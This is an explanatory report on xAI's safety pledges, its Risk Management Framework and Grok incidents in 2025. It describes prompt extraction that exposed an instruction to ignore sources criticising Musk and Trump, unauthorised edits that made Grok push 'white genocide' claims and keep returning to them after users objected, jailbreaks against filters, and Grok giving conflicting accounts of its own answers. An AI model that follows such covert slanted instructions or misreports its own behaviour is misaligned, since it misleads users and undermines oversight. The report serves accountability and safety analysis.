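# xAI's safety commitments and its conduct in releasing Grok

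## What xAI promised and how its conduct can be checked

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It develops Grok, a family of large language models: programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to answer questions, write code and hold conversations. In May 2024 xAI and 15 other organisations promised, at a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted, to publish policies for managing the most severe risks of their models and to hold back any model whose risks they could not contain. Since then xAI has missed a deadline, launched a flagship model without a safety report and drawn regulators' attention over images that Grok produced. How much of this broke a promise depends on the exact words xAI put its name to, and they are narrower than the headlines about them.

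Users of X (formerly Twitter) can mention @grok in a post and receive a public reply. xAI also offers Grok through a website and phone apps, where conversations are private, and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms build Grok into their own software. These differences affect how easily outsiders can check xAI's conduct, because thousands of people can see a bad reply on X within minutes, while a bad answer in the app may leave no public trace. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly users at the end of March 2026, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features.

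xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The company took the name SpaceXAI that July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported, and in October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. The promises of 2024 and 2025 carry the older name, xAI.

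### System prompts, model cards and capability tests

Grok's behaviour depends partly on its training, which takes months, and partly on its system prompt, a set of instructions that xAI places before each user's message. An employee can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the new version applies to every conversation on the service that uses it. xAI counts the prompt among its safeguards. Its Risk Management Framework (RMF), the safety policy it issued in final form on August 20, 2025, describes using system prompts to enforce refusals and to tell its models not to deceive users (xAI, 2025).

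xAI publishes prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok account on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some developers disclose less. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, does not publish the prompt for its own hosted service, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). An xAI co-founder said that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do", a remark that the programmer Simon Willison highlighted on his blog. But in July 2025, Willison noticed that xAI had blamed an incident on a line of prompt text that did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. Staff were updating the public copy by hand. The GitHub page therefore shows what xAI chose to post, but it is weaker evidence of which prompt Grok was using on a given day.

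A model card, or system card, is the report a developer publishes on what a model can do, which safety tests the developer ran, how the model scored and what safeguards the developer added. It is the developer's own account rather than an independent audit, but it is often the only place where outsiders can find the test results. If a developer releases a model without one, outsiders have little to check.

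Some of those results come from dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The RMF names several, including BioLP-bench, for which researchers took working biology lab protocols, added to each one mistake that would make it fail and some harmless changes, and had the model find the mistake and describe it in its own words. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions from dozens of expert virologists on practical laboratory skills. Cybench has 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A high score on any of these tests does no harm by itself, but it means that the model's refusals and filters have more dangerous help to block, and a developer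 who skips the test does not know how much.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". The commitments define "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

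Only one of the promises has a deadline. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. An outsider can check whether a signatory had published its framework by then without technical knowledge.

In paragraphs II to IV, the core of the text, signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to assess whether a model had crossed them, and to describe in advance what they would do if it had. In the extreme case, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This commitment has no exception for a very useful model or for a rival that is about to release something worse. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop anything.

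Under paragraph II, companies should explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. A closing note adds, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But these provisions all use the word "should", and a company could publish only a number and claim to have met the rest in spirit.

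Paragraph VII of the Seoul text commits signatories to "public transparency" about how they carry out the other paragraphs. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Even then, they should share the details with trusted actors such as governments. The companies also affirmed their commitment to implement a separate list of current best practices, which includes publicly reporting their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. This is the closest the Seoul text comes to promising model cards. It sets no deadline or format, so a company that publishes a card six weeks after launch can argue that it has reported, though paragraph I may weaken that argument because it has signatories assess the risks before they deploy.

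The commitments are voluntary. No regulator supervises them, and the text includes no penalties or complaints procedure. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

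Sceptics could point to an earlier voluntary pledge. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four large developers had agreed to open their systems for testing before deployment, and six months later three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible UK department whether voluntary promises were enough, it answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), noted the criticism and replied that governments have long relied on voluntary commitments for emerging technology, and that this set was unusual in binding Chinese and American companies to the same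 text. ("Binding" is generous, for the reasons above.)

Events at the deadline support the sceptics more than the law firm. In March 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation non-profit METR, showed six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, and showed xAI's as a draft. Still, a public promise can be useful even if nobody enforces it. In the UK government's release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. A dated, written text is much better than nothing for that purpose.

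### What xAI put in its own framework

In its RMF of August 2025, which followed a February draft, xAI put figures on its general Seoul commitments. The RMF deals with two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, xAI concentrates on events that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control means an AI system acting against the interests of the people who are supposed to direct it. Much of the document describes intentions too general to test, but five clauses are specific enough to compare with xAI's conduct.

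| What xAI wrote | Form of words | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A deployed system stays below a dishonesty rate of 1 in 2 on the MASK test | Present tense: the criterion "is" this | Outside researchers, since MASK is a published test |
| A deployed system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | Present tense: the criterion "is" this | xAI and its partner; the question set is internal |
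| Employees can report breaches of the RMF anonymously, with protection from retaliation | "Will" | Employees |
| xAI monitors public interaction with Grok on X and responds rapidly to risks | Present tense: xAI "monitors" | The public, in part, from how fast xAI reacts |
| xAI shares benchmark results at major new releases | "May" | Anyone, if xAI publishes them |

xAI calls the two numerical limits risk acceptance criteria, meaning conditions a system must satisfy to be deployed. MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, measures honesty separately from accuracy. Testers ask the model a question neutrally and record its answer. They then pressure it to lie, and count it as dishonest if it contradicts that answer. A model that gets the facts wrong can still pass if its answers are consistent. The limit is loose, since a model could lie on 499 of 1,000 questions and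 stay within it.

The limit on restricted queries looks stricter. The system may answer up to 49 of every 1,000 questions in a set that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The questions cover steps such as planning an attack, getting round export controls or growing a pathogen in cell cultures. But the limit applies to the whole deployed system, including the filters that xAI places around the model to catch these topics and return a short refusal. A model that would answer freely on its own can therefore pass if a filter stops the questions first. xAI also did not specify whether the limit covers only plain questions or also "jailbreaks", which are tricks of wording used to get past safeguards. The system could answer far more questions when jailbreaks are used, and anyone planning a real attack would presumably try them.

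Neither limit depends on a dangerous capability evaluation. xAI named the virology test, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench in the RMF but set no maximum score for any of them, and wrote only that it planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks. It set no figure for cyberattacks and relied on training and instructing its models to refuse, saying that independent testers had found them less able than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks. A Grok model could therefore outscore expert virologists without breaching either limit, provided that the filters worked. xAI did not defend this approach, though it may be defensible because safeguards are meant to stop malicious users from misusing a capable model. xAI also gave no reason for choosing 1 in 2 or 1 in 20, although the Seoul signatories had agreed that thresholds should come with an explanation.

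Of the five clauses, only the one on anonymous reporting contains the word "will", and it oddly appears in a list of things that xAI "may publish". Sharing benchmark results is in the same list without a "will" of its own, so xAI wrote only that it may share them, and only with "relevant audiences", which need not include the public. The numerical limits are worded as firm statements, but in the opening paragraph on scope xAI described its "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" as ones that it "may utilize".

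The RMF's conditions for deployment are commitments, even though its preamble could be read strictly to mean that xAI has committed to almost nothing. A company that publishes such a condition and then deploys a system that fails it has broken its word in any ordinary sense.

The "Deployment Decisions" section at the end of the document raises a harder problem. There xAI called it conceivable that, for some kinds of release, the expected benefits of deploying a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example is releasing a model with risky hacking abilities to certain trusted parties if this would help defenders more than attackers, and few people in computer security would object to that. But the general statement covers much more than the example, and it is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul text, under which a company does not deploy a model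 if its mitigations cannot keep risk below the threshold. Both of xAI's thresholds are benchmark scores, so the statement applies to them even if xAI meant only that one bad score need not settle the question. If benefits can outweigh them, the thresholds are factors in the deployment decision rather than limits on it.

xAI replaced the RMF in December 2025 with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which it revised in June 2026, and since January 2026 a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has made some safety disclosures a legal duty. For releases between late August and December 2025, the RMF is the text that counts.

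### Half a signature in Europe

xAI's other written undertaking has law behind it. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and which appeared on July 10, 2025, offers those companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. It has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all such providers, while the one on safety and security concerns only the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

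On July 31, 2025, xAI announced that it would sign the code's safety and security chapter. Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quoted a post on X in which the company said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions were an over-reach. Apart from copyright, xAI did not name the requirements it objected to. Its position fell between those of Google, which had already said that it would sign the code, and Meta, which had said that it would not, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act.

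Although xAI declined the transparency and copyright chapters, it must still show that it meets the Act's obligations in both areas by "alternative adequate means", according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It gave up the simpler route and the legal certainty that comes with it. The decision does not imply a refusal to publish model cards. The transparency chapter centres on a form that providers use to document their models for the purposes of the Act. A company could publish excellent model cards without using this form, and completing it would not necessarily tell the public much.

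### Broken promises, weak promises and harms outside both

People who say that xAI "broke its safety commitments" often treat three kinds of conduct as one, though each deserves a different complaint. The first is breaking a promise, which means failing to do something definite that the company said it would do. Missing the Paris deadline would count, and so would deploying a system that answers one restricted query in ten. Showing that a promise was broken requires its text, the relevant date and evidence of what the company did.

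Suppose instead that xAI releases a model that lies under pressure on 45 percent of the MASK questions. xAI would have kept its promise, because that rate is within the limit it set. A critic could reasonably call the result alarming, but that would be an objection to the limit and to xAI for choosing it. Calling the result a breach would be a mistake, and xAI could easily and truthfully reply that it had stayed within its limit.

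Other harms fall outside xAI's promises. A system could produce hateful posts and sexualised pictures of real people and still satisfy both of the RMF's numerical limits, because neither limit measures such content. The clause on monitoring Grok on X comes closer to covering them, but xAI tied it to risks "such as the kind contemplated herein", in a document that is mostly about mass casualties and loss of control. xAI's basic refusal policy says its models decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes posing a risk of severe harm to others. Whether a request for a sexualised image fits that description depends on the image and the local law. Harm that no promise covered may still be illegal, and may well be worse than a missed deadline. It shows that the promises were too narrow, but does not by itself show bad faith.

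Which promise applied also depends on the date. The final RMF did not exist in February, May or July 2025, so Grok's behavior in those months can't have breached it and should be judged against the Seoul text and xAI's public statements at the time. When something went wrong, xAI usually announced a remedy, such as a new review process or a block on certain requests, which added a new promise that it could keep or break.

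## The safety framework due in May 2025

xAI published the first version of its safety policy on February 10, 2025, the day the Paris summit opened and the Seoul deadline arrived. It ran to eight pages, with the word "draft" on each. In the first paragraph xAI wrote, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months", which set a second deadline of May 10. That day passed without an update. The final RMF appeared on August 20, 102 days after the date xAI had chosen for itself and 191 days after the Seoul deadline.

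The second figure assumes that the draft did not count as the safety framework xAI had promised in Seoul. If it did count, xAI met the Seoul deadline on the day and was late only in improving the framework. Most of the case therefore depends on what xAI put in the draft.

On February 20, xAI reissued the draft with a wider exception to its safeguards. The first version let Grok answer dangerous requests only from vetted, highly trusted users, such as outside safety auditors. The second also let it answer if the information was already easy to find, for instance through an internet search. xAI didn't change the three-month sentence, so on a generous reading the three months began on February 20 and ended on May 20, a deadline xAI missed by 92 days.

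### Thresholds marked X%

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, announced on February 19 that xAI was among ten signatories that had not fulfilled every part of the Seoul pledge. Critics of xAI's draft have mainly complained that it left its thresholds blank, that it covered only future models, and that xAI did not explain how it would choose safeguards.

Paragraph II of the Seoul text requires thresholds, and xAI's draft addressed these in a table of six tests for malicious use. The table gave the threshold for each test as "X%", followed by an example in brackets and a score for comparison.

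| Test | Example threshold | Comparison score in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best language models |
| WMDP, biology questions | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Cybench | 30% | 35% for the leading model of 2024 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity questions | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

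ProtocolQA, which xAI left out of the final RMF, consists of multiple-choice questions about how to fix altered laboratory protocols. OpenAI released the model GPT-4 in 2023.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher wrote in 2026 that the draft "largely consisted of placeholders". This is plainly right about the thresholds, and xAI admitted it at the time, writing that it intended to choose the tests and set the thresholds in a future version. The draft therefore set out no thresholds, and nobody could have checked whether a Grok model had crossed one.

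Still, the example figures were surprisingly strict. Existing models had already exceeded them on four of the six tests, and on the other two the figures were well below human experts' scores. If xAI had applied them to a model without safeguards, a Grok that only matched its competitors would probably have exceeded most of them.

xAI may have meant something easier. It wrote that safeguards "are adequate only if" Grok's scores were within the thresholds, which suggests that it would test Grok with refusals and filters switched on. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the blog's author found the draft ambiguous on this point and argued that such a score would be the wrong thing to measure, because the crucial question about a dangerous model is how robust its safeguards are. A Grok that refused every virology question would score zero, whether a jailbreak took five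 minutes to find or five months.

xAI handled loss of control in the same way. The draft limit for lying on MASK was "<X%", with "<50%" as the example. xAI also proposed tests of a model's preferences, such as whether it favours gaining power or resists changes to its values, and here too it gave only letters and example figures. It conceded that its plans in this area were "not yet fully developed". Of all the example figures in the draft, the one for MASK is the only one that xAI later adopted.

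### Models that did not exist yet

xAI wrote that it expected the draft to apply to "future models not currently in development", and it defined "Grok" throughout the document as meaning only those. This had odd results. The sentence "We train Grok to robustly refuse" harmful requests is in the present tense, but by xAI's own definition it concerns systems that nobody had started to build.

The complaint about scope is therefore accurate and serious. In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, paragraph I commits companies to assess the risks of "their frontier models or systems", with no exemption for models already under way. xAI's draft left out every model that people could use in February 2025 and every model that xAI was then training. The models in training were the most likely to reach the public in the following months.

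xAI could have argued that a new policy has to start somewhere, and that it is awkward to impose fresh testing rules on a half-finished model. But it had known about the deadline for almost nine months. It also gave outsiders no way to tell which models the policy covered. xAI released Grok 4 in July, while the update was overdue, and did so without any safety reports, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. In the draft, xAI had said it intended to run its listed tests on future models before public deployment. Whether that covered Grok 4 depends on whether xAI had begun developing it by February 10, which outsiders could not tell from the draft.

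### How xAI would choose its safeguards

The third complaint needs more qualification. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the draft "failed to articulate how xAI would identify and implement risk mitigations", a phrase that closely follows paragraph III of the Seoul text.

xAI did name some safeguards. It listed three that it "may potentially utilize": training Grok to decline harmful requests, filtering what goes in and comes out, and "circuit breakers", a technique that interrupts the patterns inside a model responsible for hazardous output. It was firmer about testing, and wrote that it "will" have internal and external testers try to defeat Grok's safeguards. It also intended to make someone responsible for each main area of risk, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

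But paragraph III concerns how a company will identify and apply safeguards to keep risk within its thresholds, and xAI only listed techniques it might use. It did not specify which test results would require which safeguards, or who would decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. It could hardly have done so while the thresholds were blank, so this failing results partly from the first.

Critics paid less attention to the missing rule for stopping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies in March, checking each for nine elements that METR had earlier found in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI's draft had five: capability thresholds, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), deployment safeguards, a schedule for testing and a plan for updates. METR did not find conditions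 for halting deployment or for halting development, a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, or accountability measures. The judgement on accountability seems a little harsh, because xAI did plan to appoint risk owners and let employees report breaches anonymously. METR was generous in crediting xAI with thresholds, though it was recording which elements each policy contained, not grading their quality.

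The missing conditions for halting matter more, because halting is the subject of paragraph IV, the firmest promise in the Seoul text. xAI came close to setting one when it said it intended to have adequate safeguards before general release and defined adequate as keeping Grok within the thresholds. Together, these statements would have blocked the release of a model that failed. But the thresholds did not exist, and the draft already had the clause that lets expected benefits outweigh a bad test result. In the draft's version of the hacking example, a model with such a result might be "beneficial to release overall". The final RMF narrowed this to certain trusted parties, one of the few places where xAI tightened its wording.

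xAI published a document on time, on February 10, but it lacked the central element xAI had promised to include. It is fair to say that xAI missed the Seoul deadline if that refers to the promised content and not the publication date.

### A draft compared with nothing

The most obvious defence of xAI is that other signatories did worse. METR's March 2025 list included six companies without a framework. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had signed the commitments alongside xAI, while 01.AI and Minimax had joined later. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Among the companies with a policy, METR counted five of nine elements for both xAI and Naver, and three each for Cohere and Nvidia.

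The Midas Project put xAI in a similar position in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which gave companies letter grades for their policies. Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, launched the tracker on the first day of the Paris summit. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he described the grades as "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented, and told readers not to take them too seriously. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

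*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, said the tracker showed that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. xAI was probably one of the four, since it had published something but the Midas Project still counted it among the ten that had not fully met the commitments. The grades are one group's judgement and should carry limited weight. The Midas Project evidently applied a stricter standard than METR, because its ten included Meta, whose policy had eight of METR's nine elements.

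xAI was not the only company to hedge. Johnston complained that Meta had promised some security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and that Google had said whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers did the same. He asked whether policies with such disclaimers fulfilled a commitment. If xAI is faulted for vague wording, its larger rivals should be held to the same standard.

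These comparisons show that xAI's conduct in February was about average among companies whose record was weak overall, and better than publishing nothing. The draft gave critics specific figures to argue about, and xAI was candid in labelling it unfinished. But the comparisons do not excuse the gaps, because each company made the promise for itself, and the Midas Project counted six that had delivered every component after the same nine months. Much of a draft's value also depends on the version that follows, for which xAI had given a date.

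### After May 10

The Midas Project pointed out that xAI had published no final framework by May 10, and Çelebi reported this four days later. (Çelebi's article places the draft's release at the Seoul summit, but that summit had taken place the previous May.) This finding can be checked by date alone, unlike the February grades, which depended on opinions about what a good framework contains.

xAI had written that it "plan[ned]" to publish within three months, so a strict reader could say that it missed a target without breaking a promise. That distinction counts for something, and it makes the May deadline a weaker commitment than the Seoul one. It doesn't count for much when the company chose the date and controlled the document. Some later accounts have also confused the two deadlines. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, put the final version "six months past its self-imposed deadline",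 but six months is the delay against the Seoul date. Against xAI's own date it was a little over three.

xAI does not appear to have explained the delay. In the final RMF, xAI mentioned neither the draft nor the missed date. There may have been a respectable reason. Besides its work with SecureBio on the restricted queries, xAI consulted several other organisations about which steps towards a weapon its filters should block. Work of that kind takes time, and a short notice in May explaining this would have cost xAI very little.

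After the extra months, xAI's final framework better addressed two of the three complaints. xAI dropped the restriction to future models, and for biological and chemical weapons it explained which requests it would block and how. Its changes to the thresholds were mixed, as it set two real limits but abandoned the six example figures for biology and hacking. AI Lab Watch considered that loss the biggest difference between the versions. xAI also loosened its emergency plans. The draft said it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat, but the final version says it "may" do so if it decides that this is warranted.

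The Seoul signatories had allowed companies to change their approach if they explained the changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". xAI published its new approach without giving reasons for dropping the six figures or softening the emergency plan. This is a smaller failing than the delay, but it also falls short of the Seoul text, and the August publication did not correct it.

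## Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions, February and May 2025

Within days of reissuing its draft framework on February 20, 2025, xAI had to explain why Grok was ignoring criticism of its owner. The company had released Grok 3 the week before, and people on X were asking it who spread the most disinformation there. According to eWeek, one user also asked Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed to find an answer. Grok's list included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reported that screenshots of the line came from an X account called Wyatt Walls.

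Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed that the line was real. He said an employee had added it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In a separate post he described this person as a former OpenAI employee who had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He said xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk "was not involved at any point". He thought the system was working as it should, because xAI kept its prompts open.

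Babuschkin was right that openness let outsiders catch the edit. But xAI did not promise to publish its prompts until May, so in February "open" meant that a user could get Grok to recite them. The prompt also included an instruction never to display it, as The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) noted. Babuschkin said this was only to keep the text from appearing in ordinary answers. By his own account, one person had changed what Grok told the public without anyone else's agreement, and xAI acted only after its users complained.

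Removing the line did not clearly restore the old answers. When Nolan put the same questions to Grok, it replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation" but added that he was not the "top dog". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cited tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or adjustments to Grok's output. An ordinary model update or different search results could have had the same effect, so the tests are weak evidence of deliberate steering. The prompt is only one of several ways to change a model's answers, and Babuschkin replied "Good point" when asked to be more open about the others.

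### South Africa in unrelated replies

The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when someone changed the prompt of the @grok account. For several hours that day, Grok answered all sorts of questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that white farmers there are victims of an organised campaign of killing. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document these answers.

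When a user asked how many times the television channel HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then brought up "white genocide" and an anti-apartheid chant, according to SpaceDaily. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reported that Grok did much the same when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. It also did so when another user asked about a picture of a dog. When people told Grok that it was off topic, it apologised and immediately returned to the subject of South Africa.

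The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted a statement late on Thursday. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and said that this broke its internal policies and core values. It said it had investigated thoroughly and found that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", wording that does not identify who did it.

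### Doubts about the Holocaust death toll

That same Thursday, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok cited historical records for a figure of about six million, but then wrote that it was sceptical of such figures because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide. The Independent pointed out that the US State Department counts gross minimisation of the number of victims as Holocaust denial.

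The widely reported explanation came from Grok itself. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* quoted a reply that attributed Grok's answer on the Holocaust to an "unauthorized change to my programming on May 14", corrected by May 15. This is poor evidence, because a language model asked why it wrote something produces a plausible account, and the story of the unauthorised change was by then all over X. Grok's accounts also conflicted. Another reply, quoted by Futurism, described the same answer as "nuanced, not skeptical". The Decoder reported that xAI did not say whether the edit was responsible.

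The edit may have caused Grok's answer about the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that the altered prompt had made Grok suspicious of "mainstream narratives" in general, though the only text of that prompt in circulation came from Grok itself. Another possible cause is the instructions xAI published on GitHub that Thursday, which described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it to "not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", according to Newsday. Those lines could easily produce such an answer, and they fit the timing a little better, since the South Africa replies had stopped on Wednesday. If they were the cause, the fault lay in text that xAI had approved. By May 21, The Decoder found, Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

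### What xAI never disclosed

xAI explained less in May than it had in February, when Babuschkin described the employee, offered a motive and denied that Musk was involved. In May the company did not say who had changed the prompt, why, or how the person got round the review, and it did not publish the inserted text. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* reported that xAI did not respond when asked whether it had suspended or dismissed anyone or would identify the person.

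VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* listed a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a botched experiment as possible explanations, and nothing xAI has released rules any of them out. Many observers suspected Musk, who is from South Africa and often shares claims that white people there face disproportionate violence. The Trump administration had granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans that week, and both edits pushed Grok towards Musk's interests or opinions.

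This evidence is circumstantial, and the crudeness of the May edit makes it less likely that xAI's leadership planned it. A company trying to shift its chatbot's politics would be unlikely to have it bring up South Africa with baseball fans. An employee could also have acted alone, guessing at what the boss would like, which is close to how Babuschkin described the February edit. xAI's account is therefore plausible but unproven, and only the company has the records that could settle the question.

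xAI had a fair reason to withhold the employee's name, but it is much harder to see a good reason for withholding the inserted text, which would have let outsiders check whether the instruction explained the South Africa replies and the Holocaust post. Even if xAI's account is entirely true, people changed Grok's prompt without permission twice in about 80 days, and the first change should have been enough warning.

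### How one edit reaches every reply

The speed of the May incident follows from how a chatbot uses its system prompt.

1. xAI keeps the prompt as a template, a text file with blanks for details that vary between conversations.
2. When someone mentions @grok, software fills in the template, adds the user's post below it and sends everything to the model as one long text.
3. The model writes its reply a fragment at a time, and every fragment depends on all the text above it, including the prompt.
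4. For the next user, the software starts again from the same template.

An edit to the template therefore affects every later reply without any retraining. xAI's framework gives another reason why users could not talk Grok out of following the edit. In a passage that AI Lab Watch quoted, the company wrote that it trains its models to obey an "instruction hierarchy", which normally means that the developer's instructions outrank the user's. A user's complaint ranks below the altered prompt, which Grok read again before answering. This would explain why Grok apologised and then said more about South Africa. It would also explain why Grok often began on topic, since it had both a question to answer and a subject to raise.

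Changing a model's internals takes much more work than editing its prompt. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of its chatbot Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the subject. Platformer explained that Anthropic's researchers first had to find the parts of the network that represent the bridge and then amplify them. Two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media thought a prompt change was more likely in Grok's case, because that is how someone would change a bot's output very quickly with no regard for side effects.

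The February edit was subtler than the May one. It removed evidence before Grok composed its answer, rather than adding a subject, so a reply could read normally while leaving out important sources. Users found the edit by reading the prompt, whereas in May anyone could see from the replies that something was wrong. If nobody outside xAI had been able to read the prompt, an edit like February's might have lasted for months.

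### What change control would have stopped

Software companies have long had methods, known as change control, for preventing one person from altering a live service alone. The simplest is to let only a few people edit the live prompt. Another is review, in which a second person must approve a change before it takes effect. Review works only if the deployment software rejects unapproved changes, since otherwise an employee can skip the step.

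A log of who changed what and when doesn't prevent unauthorised changes to the prompt by itself, but it can alert a manager to one at 3:15 a.m., and it discourages people who know that colleagues will trace the edit to them. Developers can also test a new prompt on a few hundred ordinary questions before release, or try it on a small share of users first.

According to Babuschkin, the employee who made the February change asked nobody, so an enforced review would at least have meant that a colleague saw the line. A routine test might have missed it unless it included a question about Musk. In May, almost any test would have caught the problem, since even a question about baseball revealed it. xAI already had a review process by then, but no way to ensure that every change went through it.

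Review does not prevent changes that management wants. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* described how reporters recreated older versions of the bot by combining Grok's API with prompts xAI had used at different times. They asked each version 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and concluded that xAI had repeatedly adjusted Grok in favour of conservative positions, sometimes in direct response to Musk's complaints. Nobody has suggested that those edits were unauthorised, and a reviewer at xAI would presumably have approved them.

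### Three remedies and their record

In its May statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and to set up a monitoring team that would respond to bad answers 24 hours a day. The promise to publish the prompts was the easiest for outsiders to verify and also the most ambitious, because xAI said the public could give feedback on "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

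xAI posted prompts at once, and for a while this was more than a gesture. In July 2025, after users noticed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI published the new lines meant to stop it, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact edits. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that the repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the @grok account and a feature that explains posts on X, as well as text that xAI adds to requests through the API. Of the eight developers it compared, only Anthropic also published prompts for its main chatbot, and Anthropic's published version left out the descriptions of the tools that the model can use.

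But the repository was incomplete. For example, it lacked the text that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, urged xAI to have the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. (He added that the refusal in the title may have been a display bug.) He also noted that Babuschkin had deleted his February post about letting users see what xAI asks of Grok. Grok's website later exposed prompts for characters including a romantic companion, a therapist and one instructed to convince users of conspiracy theories, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. The Future of Life Institute's list of the repository's contents that November does not include these prompts.

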